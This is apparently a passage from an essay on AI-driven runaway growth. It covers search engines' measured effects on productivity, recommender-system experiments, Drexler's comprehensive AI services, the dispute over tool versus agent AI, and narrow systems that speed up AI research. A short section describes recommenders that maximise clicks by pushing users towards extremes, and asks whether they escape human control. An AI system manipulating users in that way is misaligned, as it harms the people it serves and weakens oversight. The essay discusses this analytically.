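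For software, whether growth runs away depends on how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. In Jones's model this number is *λ* divided by *β*, and it is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1. Epoch's estimates for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted for other kinds of progress and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, doubling the AI workforce makes its software efficient enough to run 2.3 times as many workers on the same computers, so the next doubling comes sooner. At 0.4, doubling the workforce makes room for only 1.3 times as many, and progress slows.

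This is a substantive answer to Thorstad because it replaces a general suspicion about research with measurements from the field in question. It isn't decisive, since the range includes numbers well below 1, and Davidson and colleagues give the software loop even odds. They also set aside human bottlenecks such as regulation, and their estimates apply only after AI has taken over the work. A high return on AI labour doesn't help much while people still do an essential part of the research, so the estimates don't resolve the problem of weak links.

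Better measurements may not settle the matter soon. Ord notes that a tiny change in returns completely changes how a loop near the borderline behaves, and that every available measure of AI ability is rough. Even a clear result would cover only a few years, while a singularity depends on how returns behave as ability keeps rising. His example is an AI system whose ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Even if this pattern continued forever, the system's ability would be finite on every date, although its growth would look like the start of a singularity.

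## Have search engines and recommender systems sped up work, science or growth?

Search engines have made answering questions much quicker, and people value them very highly. Their effect on science and national growth is much harder to detect. US productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, when the web was new, and fell after about 2004, even though people were searching more. Recommender systems change what people buy and watch, but there is little evidence that they speed up invention.

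### The time to answer one question

An experiment at the University of Michigan gives the clearest measure of the time saved. Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013), in *A day without a search engine*, had people answer the same questions either on the web or in a university library. Answering a question took 7 minutes on average on the web and 22 in the library. People found an answer to almost every question online, compared with about 90% in the library. For factual questions, 66% of the web answers were correct, compared with 43% of the library answers.

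Chen, Jeon and Kim (2010) described the design in an earlier working paper. They started with 600 different queries from a major search engine and dropped those that only made sense online, such as searches for a particular website. Trained students turned the rest into questions, and 305 of these went into the experiment. Half of the 244 participants searched for answers to five questions each and earned up to $4 per answer, while the other half watched and timed them.

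Parts of the design favoured the web, including the questions, which people had originally typed into a search engine, presumably expecting it to help. The published experiment therefore added questions that people had sent to the Internet Public Library, a reference service. Searching the web was still faster for those, taking 9 minutes compared with 19 in the physical library, but raters judged the physical library's sources better overall.

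Other parts of the experiment favoured the library. Timing started once people were inside, so the trip there didn't count. Most library searches also began with the computer catalogue, which is a search tool too. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of search and provides little evidence about a world without search tools.

How much faster work gets depends on how many such questions come up. If an office worker has two a day, answering them would take 44 minutes in the library or 14 minutes on the web, out of an eight-hour day. The half hour saved lets the worker do about 7% more, and even instant answers would raise this one-off gain only to 10%. This estimate leaves out questions that nobody would have walked to a library to answer, which may be most of what people search for.

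### The price of giving up search

Another way to measure the benefit of an online service is to ask how much money people would accept to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, gave people a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for a certain sum. They varied the sum from person to person to estimate the amount at which half would accept. According to MIT Sloan, the median user wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, compared with $8,414 for e-mail and $3,648 for digital maps.

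These figures estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018) argued in a working paper that changes in this surplus are in principle a better measure of well-being than gross domestic product (GDP). The argument is especially strong for search, because users pay nothing and most of the benefit is never recorded as a sale.

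The $17,530 figure for search deserves some caution because the choice was hypothetical and the amount was more than half of a typical American's annual income at the time. Time savings can't easily explain it. At $25 an hour, 15 minutes is worth $6.25, so a person would need to save 15 minutes nearly eight times a day to reach that figure in a year.

Even if the figure is right, it measures the loss if the whole service disappeared at once, which isn't evidence of acceleration. Acceleration depends on how much search adds each year and whether that amount is growing. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, the economist Robert Gordon (2012) asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or running water and indoor toilets. Most people would keep the plumbing, even though it stopped speeding up American growth generations ago.

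The dollar value people place on having search can also rise when search itself hasn't improved. Once shops stop printing catalogues and nobody keeps a telephone directory, a person without a search engine is worse off than someone was in 1990. The estimate for search had risen from $14,760 a year earlier. Repeated increases of that size would be more interesting than the level, but the two estimates' margins of error overlapped, so even this increase is uncertain.

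### What happened when journals went online

Faster search could matter more in science than anywhere else, because discoveries can lead to better research tools. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans studied 34 million articles, their citations and the dates when journals went online. As more of a journal's back issues came online, scholars cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles.

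Evans thought this was because searching had replaced browsing. People leafing through a printed volume come across articles they weren't looking for, whereas search engines and links lead them quickly to articles that others already cite. Researchers might reach agreement faster this way, but they would also forget more ideas that had never caught on. If so, search would make each scientist faster but reduce how much the field explores.

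Other researchers found that citations were spreading out. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault reported in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009) that a growing share of papers received citations. Two papers from the team behind Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, supported this. In *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014), Verstak and colleagues found that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. In *Rise of the Rest* (2014), Acharya and colleagues found that 245 of the thousand most-cited papers in a typical field came from outside the elite journals in 2013, up from 149 in 1995. Google has a stake in these results, but the trend also appears in the independent study by Larivière and colleagues.

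These replies don't strictly contradict Evans. He compared journals by how much of their content was online, while his critics tracked science as a whole, where longer reference lists or more scientists could spread citations regardless of online access. But data like his can mislead. In *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, McCabe and Snyder (2015) studied economics and business journals and found that the enormous citation gains reported in earlier work vanished once they controlled for article quality. They didn't test whether citations had narrowed, though, and nobody in this dispute measured how fast scientists make discoveries.

 

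AI tools show a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

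The tools may not have caused the extra papers, since productive and well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner. The narrowing of research is more relevant to runaway growth. AI tools work best where data are plentiful, so they draw researchers towards problems where progress was already fast, while bottlenecks tend to be in questions with little data.

### US productivity since the mid-1990s

If search had set off an acceleration, output per hour of work should have grown faster and faster as search spread. The growth rates for the first two periods below come from *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017).

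| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year | State of search |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | Spreads from a few early users to most people online |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | Moves onto phones and into daily habit |
| 2025 | 1.9% to 2.7%, depending on the estimate | Adds language models |

By about 2004, more than 107 million Americans, or 84% of the country's internet users, had used a search engine, according to Pew Research Center. They made about 3.9 billion searches a month. Search kept growing after that, but productivity growth more than halved. Search can't have started the earlier productivity boom either, because that began in about 1995, three years before Google existed.

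Gordon (2016) argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that the boom was a single wave of change, in which offices replaced paper, filing cabinets and card catalogues with computers and the web. Most offices had finished by about 2004. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra hours and capital can't explain, grew by 1.03% a year from 1994 to 2004 and by 0.40% a year in the following decade, compared with 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970. In his account, computers and the internet together raised growth less than electricity and the combustion engine had.

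Search engines may have slowed the long decline in American research productivity, but they have not reversed it. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while its productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

Economists disagree about whether growth has picked up. Brynjolfsson estimates that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He believes firms are starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI, but he wants to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives a lower estimate of about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average.

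CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adds that output grew by about 5% a year in the late 1990s, well above its usual 3%. Productivity also jumped after the 2009 crisis, but only because hours of work fell faster than output, and CSIS thinks recent growth looks more like the post-2009 jump. Even productivity growth of 2.7% would only match the 1990s boom, and it would probably be due mostly to language models and the spending on them, because search was already a mature technology.

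### Could free services hide the growth?

Official statistics may miss much of the benefit of search engines, since GDP mostly covers things people pay for. If a free search replaces a paid directory, measured output can fall while people become better off. Some economists therefore suspected that the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 was partly a measurement error.

Syverson tested this idea in four ways. He first calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. For the idea to hold, hidden benefits would have to account for most of that gap.

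- **Other countries:** Dozens of them slowed down too, and the size of the slowdown had nothing to do with how heavily they used or produced digital technology.
- **Value to users:** The estimates of consumer surplus from the internet that existed at the time fell far short of $3 trillion.
- **Digital industries:** To account for even a modest part of the gap, their true growth would have to be several times the measured figure.
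- **Incomes:** If firms paid workers to make things and then gave them away, national income should exceed measured output. It did, but the difference appeared before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

The later work on giving up search weakens the second test. If 240 million Americans each valued search at $17,530, the total would be about $4 trillion, which is more than the gap. Multiplying a median is crude, but the result suggests the hidden benefits could be very large.

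But hidden benefits can explain the slowdown only if they grew faster after 2004 than before. Suppose search went from almost no American users in 1995 to 107 million in 2004 and 240 million in 2015, gaining about 12 million a year in both periods. If every user valued it equally, counting the benefit would raise growth by a similar amount before and after 2004, and the slowdown would remain. Search may have become much more valuable to each user once it was on their phone, which would change the result, but that explanation would have to outweigh the evidence from Syverson's other three tests.

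### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing and AI might push the economy across a boundary after which growth rises rapidly. Computing has improved fast enough to raise the question. Nordhaus calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014.

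Cheap computing transforms the whole economy only if it can replace other things, above all human work. If it can, firms buy so much more of it that they spend a growing share of their money on it even as the price falls. If it can't, computing becomes a minor expense, like salt. Nordhaus turned this reasoning into six signs of an approaching singularity:

- capital, such as machines and software, easily replaces labour;
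- productivity growth is rising;
- capital receives a rising share of income;
- the amount of capital per unit of output is rising, and eventually accelerating;
- information technology makes up a rising share of capital;
- official statistics miss a rising amount of productivity growth.

Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that the evidence went against four of the six tests. In the other two, the trends were toward a singularity, but so slow that growth would need a century or more to exceed 20% a year. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson pointed out that Nordhaus's model was far from the only possible one. The tests also rely on trends in the existing economy, so they would give little warning of a machine still in the laboratory.

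Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's signs and adds others. The lab dropped capital per unit of output because very productive machines could eventually make it fall, which leaves its expected direction unclear. It dropped two more signs because they are hard to measure. In July 2026, the 12 indicators stood as follows.

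| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; energy consumption; two measures of how much spending reaches capital through the supply chain |

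The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates.

The two strong results don't necessarily show that anything has sped up. The lab simulates how each indicator would have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level, with its usual ups and downs, and calls the evidence strong when the real value is in the top 5% of the simulations. An indicator that has been climbing steadily since before 2010 can therefore qualify, and both strong indicators are continuing long upward trends. All three direct measures of growth are neutral.

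### Growth without search

None of these figures can show how the economy would have grown without search engines. Search arrived together with cheap computers, broadband and later smartphones, and it reached every rich country at about the same time, so there is no similar country that had those technologies but not search.

A useful gain could also be too small to detect in growth figures. If search made the whole economy 7% more productive, as in the office worker example, and the gain built up over 20 years, it would add about a third of a percentage point a year. Productivity growth after 2004 might then have been 1% without search instead of 1.3%, but growth often changes by more than this difference from one year to the next. An acceleration on the scale of Hanson's, with the economy doubling every few weeks, would show up clearly.

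Smaller comparisons give some idea of whether better access to information leads to inventions. Before patents were online, the US patent office opened patent collections in libraries around the country. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, found that local patenting then rose by 8% to 20% compared with similar regions. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the Great Firewall*, found that after the Chinese government blocked Google, inventors in China drew less on distant fields of technology than inventors in nearby places that still had access.

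So search probably does lead to more inventions. Because Chinese inventors could still use Baidu, a domestic search engine, the study measured the effect of losing one good engine, not all search. But for a feedback loop, those inventions would also have to lead to much better search or faster research, and neither study tested whether they did. If they didn't, the extra patents are another one-off gain.

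### What recommender systems change

Recommender systems are easier to test, because a company can show different lists to different users. Counting clicks overstates their effect on sales. A person who looks at a winter hat and clicks on recommended gloves might have searched for gloves anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied products on Amazon whose traffic had suddenly jumped and checked how many visitors clicked through to the recommended items. They estimated that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them.

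Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment with more than a million users of a large North American retailer. Recommendations based on other customers' behaviour helped individuals explore new products, but different people tended to explore the same ones. Sales of niche products rose, but sales of popular products rose more, so overall sales became more concentrated.

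Spotify got the opposite result with podcasts. Holtz and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, compared personal recommendations with lists of popular podcasts among about 900,000 users. Personal recommendations increased listening by 29%. They made each person's choices about 12% less varied, but choices across all users became 6% more varied. The results may differ because the recommendations were compared with different baselines, and a list of popular podcasts already pushes everyone towards the same few programmes.

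Recommender systems have mixed effects on attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms, but three months later their political attitudes and polarisation had barely changed.

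A more targeted change did have an effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in 1,256 X users' feeds. Within ten days, this shifted users' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect lasts.

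None of these experiments measured innovation. Recommenders might encourage it by helping inventors find buyers for unusual products, or by showing scientists papers they would have missed. They might also slow it down if people spend more time viewing and less time working or studying. Better podcast recommendations lead to more listening, which produces more data for recommendations, but this loop doesn't speed up chip design or drug testing.

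### Have recommenders already escaped control?

Some people see recommenders as an early case of machines pursuing goals nobody intended. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system trained to maximise clicks can do so by changing its users as well as learning what they like. If people with extreme views click more predictably, the system may gradually push users towards extremes, even though no engineer asked for that.

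The mechanism is plausible, but these systems are not literally beyond human control. Guess and colleagues were able to switch the ranking off for thousands of people, and companies regularly change their ranking goals. The harder problem is that companies earn money from attention and may not want to make changes that reduce it. Users and governments often can't see what the systems are doing.

People could also lose control of an AI system without it speeding up research or growth. A recommender could make millions of people angrier and more distracted without anyone being able to stop it, and this would probably slow both down.

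## Could many narrow systems together automate AI research?

Runaway growth is possible only if no essential task still depends on people. A search engine can't meet that condition, but a large enough collection of narrow systems might, with a different program for each task. The collection wouldn't have to cover the whole economy at first. If it covered all of AI research, it could produce better versions of its own programs, which could take over other work later.

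### Drexler's services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed this idea in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes AI as a growing set of services, each of which performs a task, such as translation, speech recognition or internet search, for a person or another program. Some services develop new services, and he calls the complete set "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS.

His argument that machines will take over AI research is short:

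1. Advances in AI will let machines automate or speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let machines automate or speed up those parts too.

The first step is an assumption that Drexler offers to anyone who takes advanced AI seriously, and he doesn't specify in it whether the machines are narrow. The argument is therefore a reason to think AI research is no safer from automation than other work, but not a reason to think narrow systems could automate it.

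Some AI research work was already automated in 2019. Software toolkits handled routine parts of building a neural network, and other programs tuned its settings. Automated searches had found better training algorithms and network structures. But people had to define the range of options for each search, and Drexler expected new ranges and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He still thought faster testing of human ideas could greatly speed up research, including research on automation.

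A full set of development services would have to do much more. Suppose a hospital wants software that finds fractures in X-rays. One service interprets the request and asks the hospital whether missed fractures are worse than false alarms. Others suggest a design, train the system and test it. Once doctors use the software, further services monitor it for errors, assess the doctors' feedback and produce upgrades.

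Each of these builders is a product of AI research, so together they can build better ones without any program having to rewrite itself. Drexler compares this to today's research community, where loosely connected groups improve different parts of the technology.

He also argues that people needn't slow the loop down. A better training algorithm doesn't affect the outside world until someone uses it, so he thinks basic research needs little human guidance and could run fast. People would mostly guide applications, where the work includes finding out what they want. This is reasonable for supervision, but people would still slow the loop down if they had to supply the ideas.

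### Matching tasks to systems

The collection is useful only if each task reaches a system that can do it. Drexler's proposed method is the one that recommender systems use to match products to customers, and it resembles the way Google's RankEmbed matches pages to queries. Every task and every service gets its own list of numbers, or vector, and training places each task close to the services that do it well. A common measure of closeness is

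$$\text{similarity}(t, s) = \frac{t \cdot s}{|t|\,|s|}$$

The top of the fraction is the same comparison RankEmbed makes, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose the three entries stand for vision, language and speed, and the task of marking fields on a satellite photo is (3, 0, 1). A land-mapping service at (4, 1, 1) has a similarity of 0.97 to the task, and a translation service at (0, 4, 1) has 0.08, so the task goes to the land-mapping service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of entries, and usually nobody can say what a single entry means.

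Speed is not a problem. Drexler cites an algorithm that takes milliseconds to find 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors. The online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

He pictures the services as tiles on a floor that represents all possible tasks. If a task falls into a gap between tiles, a slower service trains a new system to fill it. If that fails, a still broader and more expensive service does AI research, searching for new network structures, training methods and data.

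That last layer has the hardest job, because a new research problem is likely to be far from every existing tile. Matching also requires a correct description of the task, which is hard to give when a failed experiment creates a task nobody had listed. When a training run fails, for example, the cause might be bad data, a programming error or a mistaken theory. Choosing the right service requires diagnosing the cause, which is not a narrow task.

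Drexler answers that the broad services would delegate to narrower ones, as organisations do. A chemical company needs experts in organic chemistry, finance and mechanical engineering, but the person coordinating them needs to know only a little of each field. This is a good argument for dividing up knowledge, but these experts are people, who can notice that an instruction makes no sense or that a problem belongs to another department. The success of companies doesn't show that the same division of labour would work if every employee could do only one thing.

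He also points to a translation network in which one part learned to send pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. These came to specialise in different aspects of language, although no one had assigned them specialities. However, engineers had trained all the parts together on one task with plenty of examples. Separately built research services would not be trained together, and there are far fewer examples of good research decisions than of good translations.

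### Would the complete collection be strong AI?

Drexler says that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. A complete collection of services could do any cognitive task, so the whole would be general AI even if every part were narrow. He rejects the assumption that general intelligence must take the form of a single agent that pursues its own goals and modifies itself.

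His services aren't always narrow in the ordinary sense either, because a service with a narrow task can have extremely broad knowledge. He imagines a translation system that has superhuman knowledge of physics, history and psychology but uses it only to translate. A language model that only writes training code would also count as a service.

Even so, a collection of narrow systems could be enough for a while. If it covered all of AI research but couldn't run a school or argue a court case, it would fall short of general AI but might still set off an acceleration in AI progress. How long this stage could last depends on how much of AI research is specialised engineering and how much is the ordinary judgement people use everywhere.

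Drexler thinks there would be little reason to build a general agent in any case. A system that could improve itself would first have to be good at developing AI, and engineers could use that ability in ordinary research instead. Combining everything into one agent would also hide the job's complexity without reducing it. Separate parts are easier to test and replace, and independent systems can check one another's work.

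This argument was more persuasive before large language models. Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. Specialised programs still play the best Go, but a single language model can now translate, describe images and write software. Such a model turned out to be easier to build than the machinery for joining thousands of narrow systems. Companies adapt these models to many jobs instead of building a separate system for each, because what a model learns from one kind of text often helps it with another.

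### The dispute over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an earlier proposal in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. His proposal would have kept people in charge of every action. A reader reposted that part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

Karnofsky's main example of what he called a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. Google Search was another of his examples. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do best on some measure, but a tool then presents the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He thought general AI could also work as a tool, and that this would make it much safer.

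So the difference between tools and agents is separate from the difference between narrow and general AI:

| | Gives advice | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A map service suggests a route | A trading program buys and sells shares |
| **General** | A chatbot suggests an experiment | A coding agent writes and runs the experiment |

Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps was far too simple to stand in for a system as complex as a human brain. He pointed to a winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and explaining one of its predictions would be much harder than explaining why Google Maps chose a particular road.

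Netflix put two of the 107 algorithms into use. It never used the larger blend that later won the grand prize, because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering effort. All those algorithms predicted film ratings, so joining them was far easier than joining services for different parts of research, as Drexler proposes.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a broader case against tools, partly on economic grounds, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People want to reach their destination, and directions only help them get there. Having a person approve each step also slows the work, so a competitor who removes that person will usually win.

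Gwern also argues that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem will get more from the same resources than one that passively receives examples. An agent can also give advice instead of acting, and with enough experience to know when acting wouldn't help, it should do at least as well as the tool.

He adds that even Google Maps does more than give advice. Thousands of drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it predicts. If everyone takes the route that looks fastest for them, everyone's journey can take longer.

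These are strong reasons to expect companies to remove people from the loop wherever they can, but weaker reasons to expect general AI to replace narrow AI. Gwern mentions that YouTube moved from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the results of its choices. This made its recommender more like an agent, but it still only recommended videos. If narrow agents could do every part of AI research, competition would support the sufficiency claim, because companies would not want to wait for people. Companies would choose a general agent only if combining narrow ones cost more or worked less well.

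### Szabo's case for specialised machines

The computer scientist Nick Szabo expected the opposite. In a 2011 blog post, he argued that specialised machines would easily beat a general intelligence in the market because the modern economy runs on extreme specialisation. He added that people had been automating their intelligence piece by piece for centuries, starting with arithmetic, followed by logic, accounting and typesetting, and that each had its own period of very fast growth.

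Szabo accepted that computers help to improve computers, as they have done since at least the first compilers and circuit design programs. He thought this process might make the economy grow faster, but he expected every such burst of growth to level off because people have a limited number of particles to compute with. Even a civilisation spreading through space can reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth.

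That limit is real but probably very distant. The economy could grow millions of times larger before reaching it, and Ord also expects an intelligence explosion to level off eventually.

Szabo's more useful point is that automated search needs a quick and accurate way to score each attempt. He noted that John Koza, a pioneer of programs that evolve other programs, had found only about 20 useful inventions in 20 years. Most were electronic circuits, which a computer can simulate well. Using the method to improve itself didn't work, because the only way to score each new version was to run it.

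His market prediction has been less accurate. General language models now do a lot of work that once needed separate programs, although specialised systems are still the best at tasks such as chess and predicting protein shapes.

### What narrow systems have improved

Ord calls learned optimisers and faster matrix multiplication "minor examples" of AI partly automating its own development. For comparison, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an invention that made all training 10% faster would equal about five weeks of ordinary progress.

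An optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, can itself be learned. In *Learning to Learn by Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016) trained one network to adjust the weights of a second. On the kinds of problem it was trained on, the first network outperformed standard hand-designed rules. It also worked when the second network was somewhat larger, but failed when the researchers changed the function inside that network's artificial neurons. People chose the training problems and designed both networks.

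Google researchers later spent about 4,000 chip-months of computing on a more general learned optimiser, VeLO. Metz and colleagues (2022) reported that it was more than four times as fast as a common optimiser with a tuned learning rate on half of their 83 test problems. Rezk and colleagues (2023) tested it independently and found that it wasn't reliably better or faster than its competitors. VeLO's developers also found that it did poorly on models much larger than those it was trained on, where a faster optimiser would save the most.

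In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph and colleagues (2017) used 500 graphics processors for four days to search for a better image classifier. The result was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28% less computation. But the program designed only a small block, and people decided which operations the block could contain and how to stack copies of it into a full network. Li and Talwalkar (2019) found that random search did about as well as a leading architecture search method on standard tests. This suggests much of the success came from the options people had chosen.

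**Matrix multiplication.** Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying grids of numbers called matrices. The school method needs 64 multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices, and a method from 1969 needs 49. *Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (Fawzi and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that searches for faster methods. After researchers turned the problem into a game with exact rules and a score, AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47, but it works only in a kind of arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. Other methods it found multiplied large matrices 10% to 20% faster on particular chips. If all of training sped up that much, the gain would equal one or two months of ordinary progress. Within days of the paper's publication, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) improved another of AlphaTensor's records,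 for 5-by-5 matrices, from 96 multiplications to 95.

*A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes a system trained to arrange the large components of a chip. The paper reports that in under six hours the system matched or beat layouts that took human experts months to produce. Google used it in several generations of its AI chips and said that it shortened the wires in one of them by about 6%. This is close to a feedback loop, since the chips are then used to train AI systems. People still designed the circuits, checked them and ran the factories.

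The size of the benefit is in dispute. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that an older search method often did better. Google's researchers answered that the critics had skipped the system's pre-training and given it far too little computing power. Both complaints matter because the system is supposed to improve with practice. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated and added details to it instead of retracting it. Outsiders still can't repeat the main comparison because Google's chip designs are secret.

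Each of these systems searched for a better solution to a problem for which people had already defined a score, which fits Szabo's point about simulation. Their gains were also mostly one-off. AlphaTensor's faster multiplication can make the next training run cheaper, but it doesn't help AlphaTensor find a new problem to work on.

### AlphaEvolve, a mixed case

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a narrow search with a general model. Gemini proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported several gains inside Google:

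- A better scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.
- An important calculation in Gemini's training became 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.
- The number of multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices fell from 49 to 48, using a method that works with complex numbers.

The second result completes a loop, since Gemini helped to speed up its own training. But a 1% saving equals only three or four days of progress at the usual rate. The researchers called the gains moderate and said each round of improvement took months.

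AlphaEvolve is broader than AlphaTensor because its search can cover almost anything people can write as a program. People no longer have to list the allowed moves, the step Drexler expected to need human insight, but they still choose the problem and write the tests. But AlphaEvolve's breadth comes from a general language model, so it is poor evidence for what narrow systems could do alone.

### AlphaFold and the rest of biology

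The best-known success of narrow AI in science is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold scored a median of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. By 2022, Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 shapes that scientists had spent decades working out.

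AlphaFold predicts protein structures, but it has not simply replaced the laboratory work of determining them. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Papers connected with AlphaFold were also about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. More productive scientists may have adopted AlphaFold sooner, so it may not have caused the whole difference. The result is still plausible, because a good prediction helps scientists interpret their measurements.

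Researchers who use AlphaFold still need experimental measurements. *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) compared its predictions with experimental data. Even AlphaFold's highest-confidence predictions had errors about twice as large as those of good experiments, and about 10% of these predictions were badly wrong.

Determining a protein's shape is also an early step in making a drug. Researchers have to find out whether the protein causes the disease, design a molecule that affects it and test the molecule in cells, animals and people. Developing a drug often takes more than ten years, and about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. AlphaFold nearly solved one stage of this process, so the later stages now determine how quickly drugs are developed.

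### General models in 2026

General models now do much more of the work of AI research than any narrow system did. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures need outside checking.

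The change has still been strikingly fast. Writing code is one task, but leading a research project includes planning it, dealing with unexpected results and deciding what to try next. People still did these jobs in every narrow system described above.

AI's overall effect on the pace of research is smaller than its share of the code suggests. Anthropic has not found that AI has produced a sustained doubling of its rate of progress. One would expect this if writing code was never the slowest part of research. People still set priorities and judge results, and experiments have to wait for computing power.

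Ord also cites an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in March 2026 let a coding agent work for about two days on improving the training of a small language model. Karpathy wrote the instructions and chose the measure of success. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time of a larger version of the model by 11%. Like an architecture search, it repeatedly made a change, trained the model and measured the result. But the agent used a general model and could edit any part of the training code, whereas the earlier searches could only choose from a list of options.

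### Impossible, or only overtaken?

No one has proved that a collection of narrow systems could never automate AI research. If every task had a clear description and a quick test, separate programs could in principle do them all. Drexler is also right that no single program would have to understand the whole process.

However, this collection of narrow systems was never close to working without people. The searches became more powerful from 2016 to 2022, but researchers still had to find each problem, describe it and decide what counted as success. More systems of the same kind would have given researchers more tools, but also more decisions about which to use. A program that took over all these decisions would probably need to be general, like the programs that are now starting to do so.

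In that sense, general models have overtaken the collection of narrow systems where it was weakest, in joining the parts together, but the parts are still useful. A general agent can call AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape or use a search engine to find a paper, just as a human researcher would, and it has little reason to do either job itself if a specialised program is faster and more accurate.

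Drexler's approach could still return for safety reasons. If governments or companies decided that general agents were too dangerous to run AI research, they could limit each system to one task and have people connect the results. Research would then be easier to inspect, but the people connecting the results would again limit its speed.

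## Were search engines a step toward general AI?

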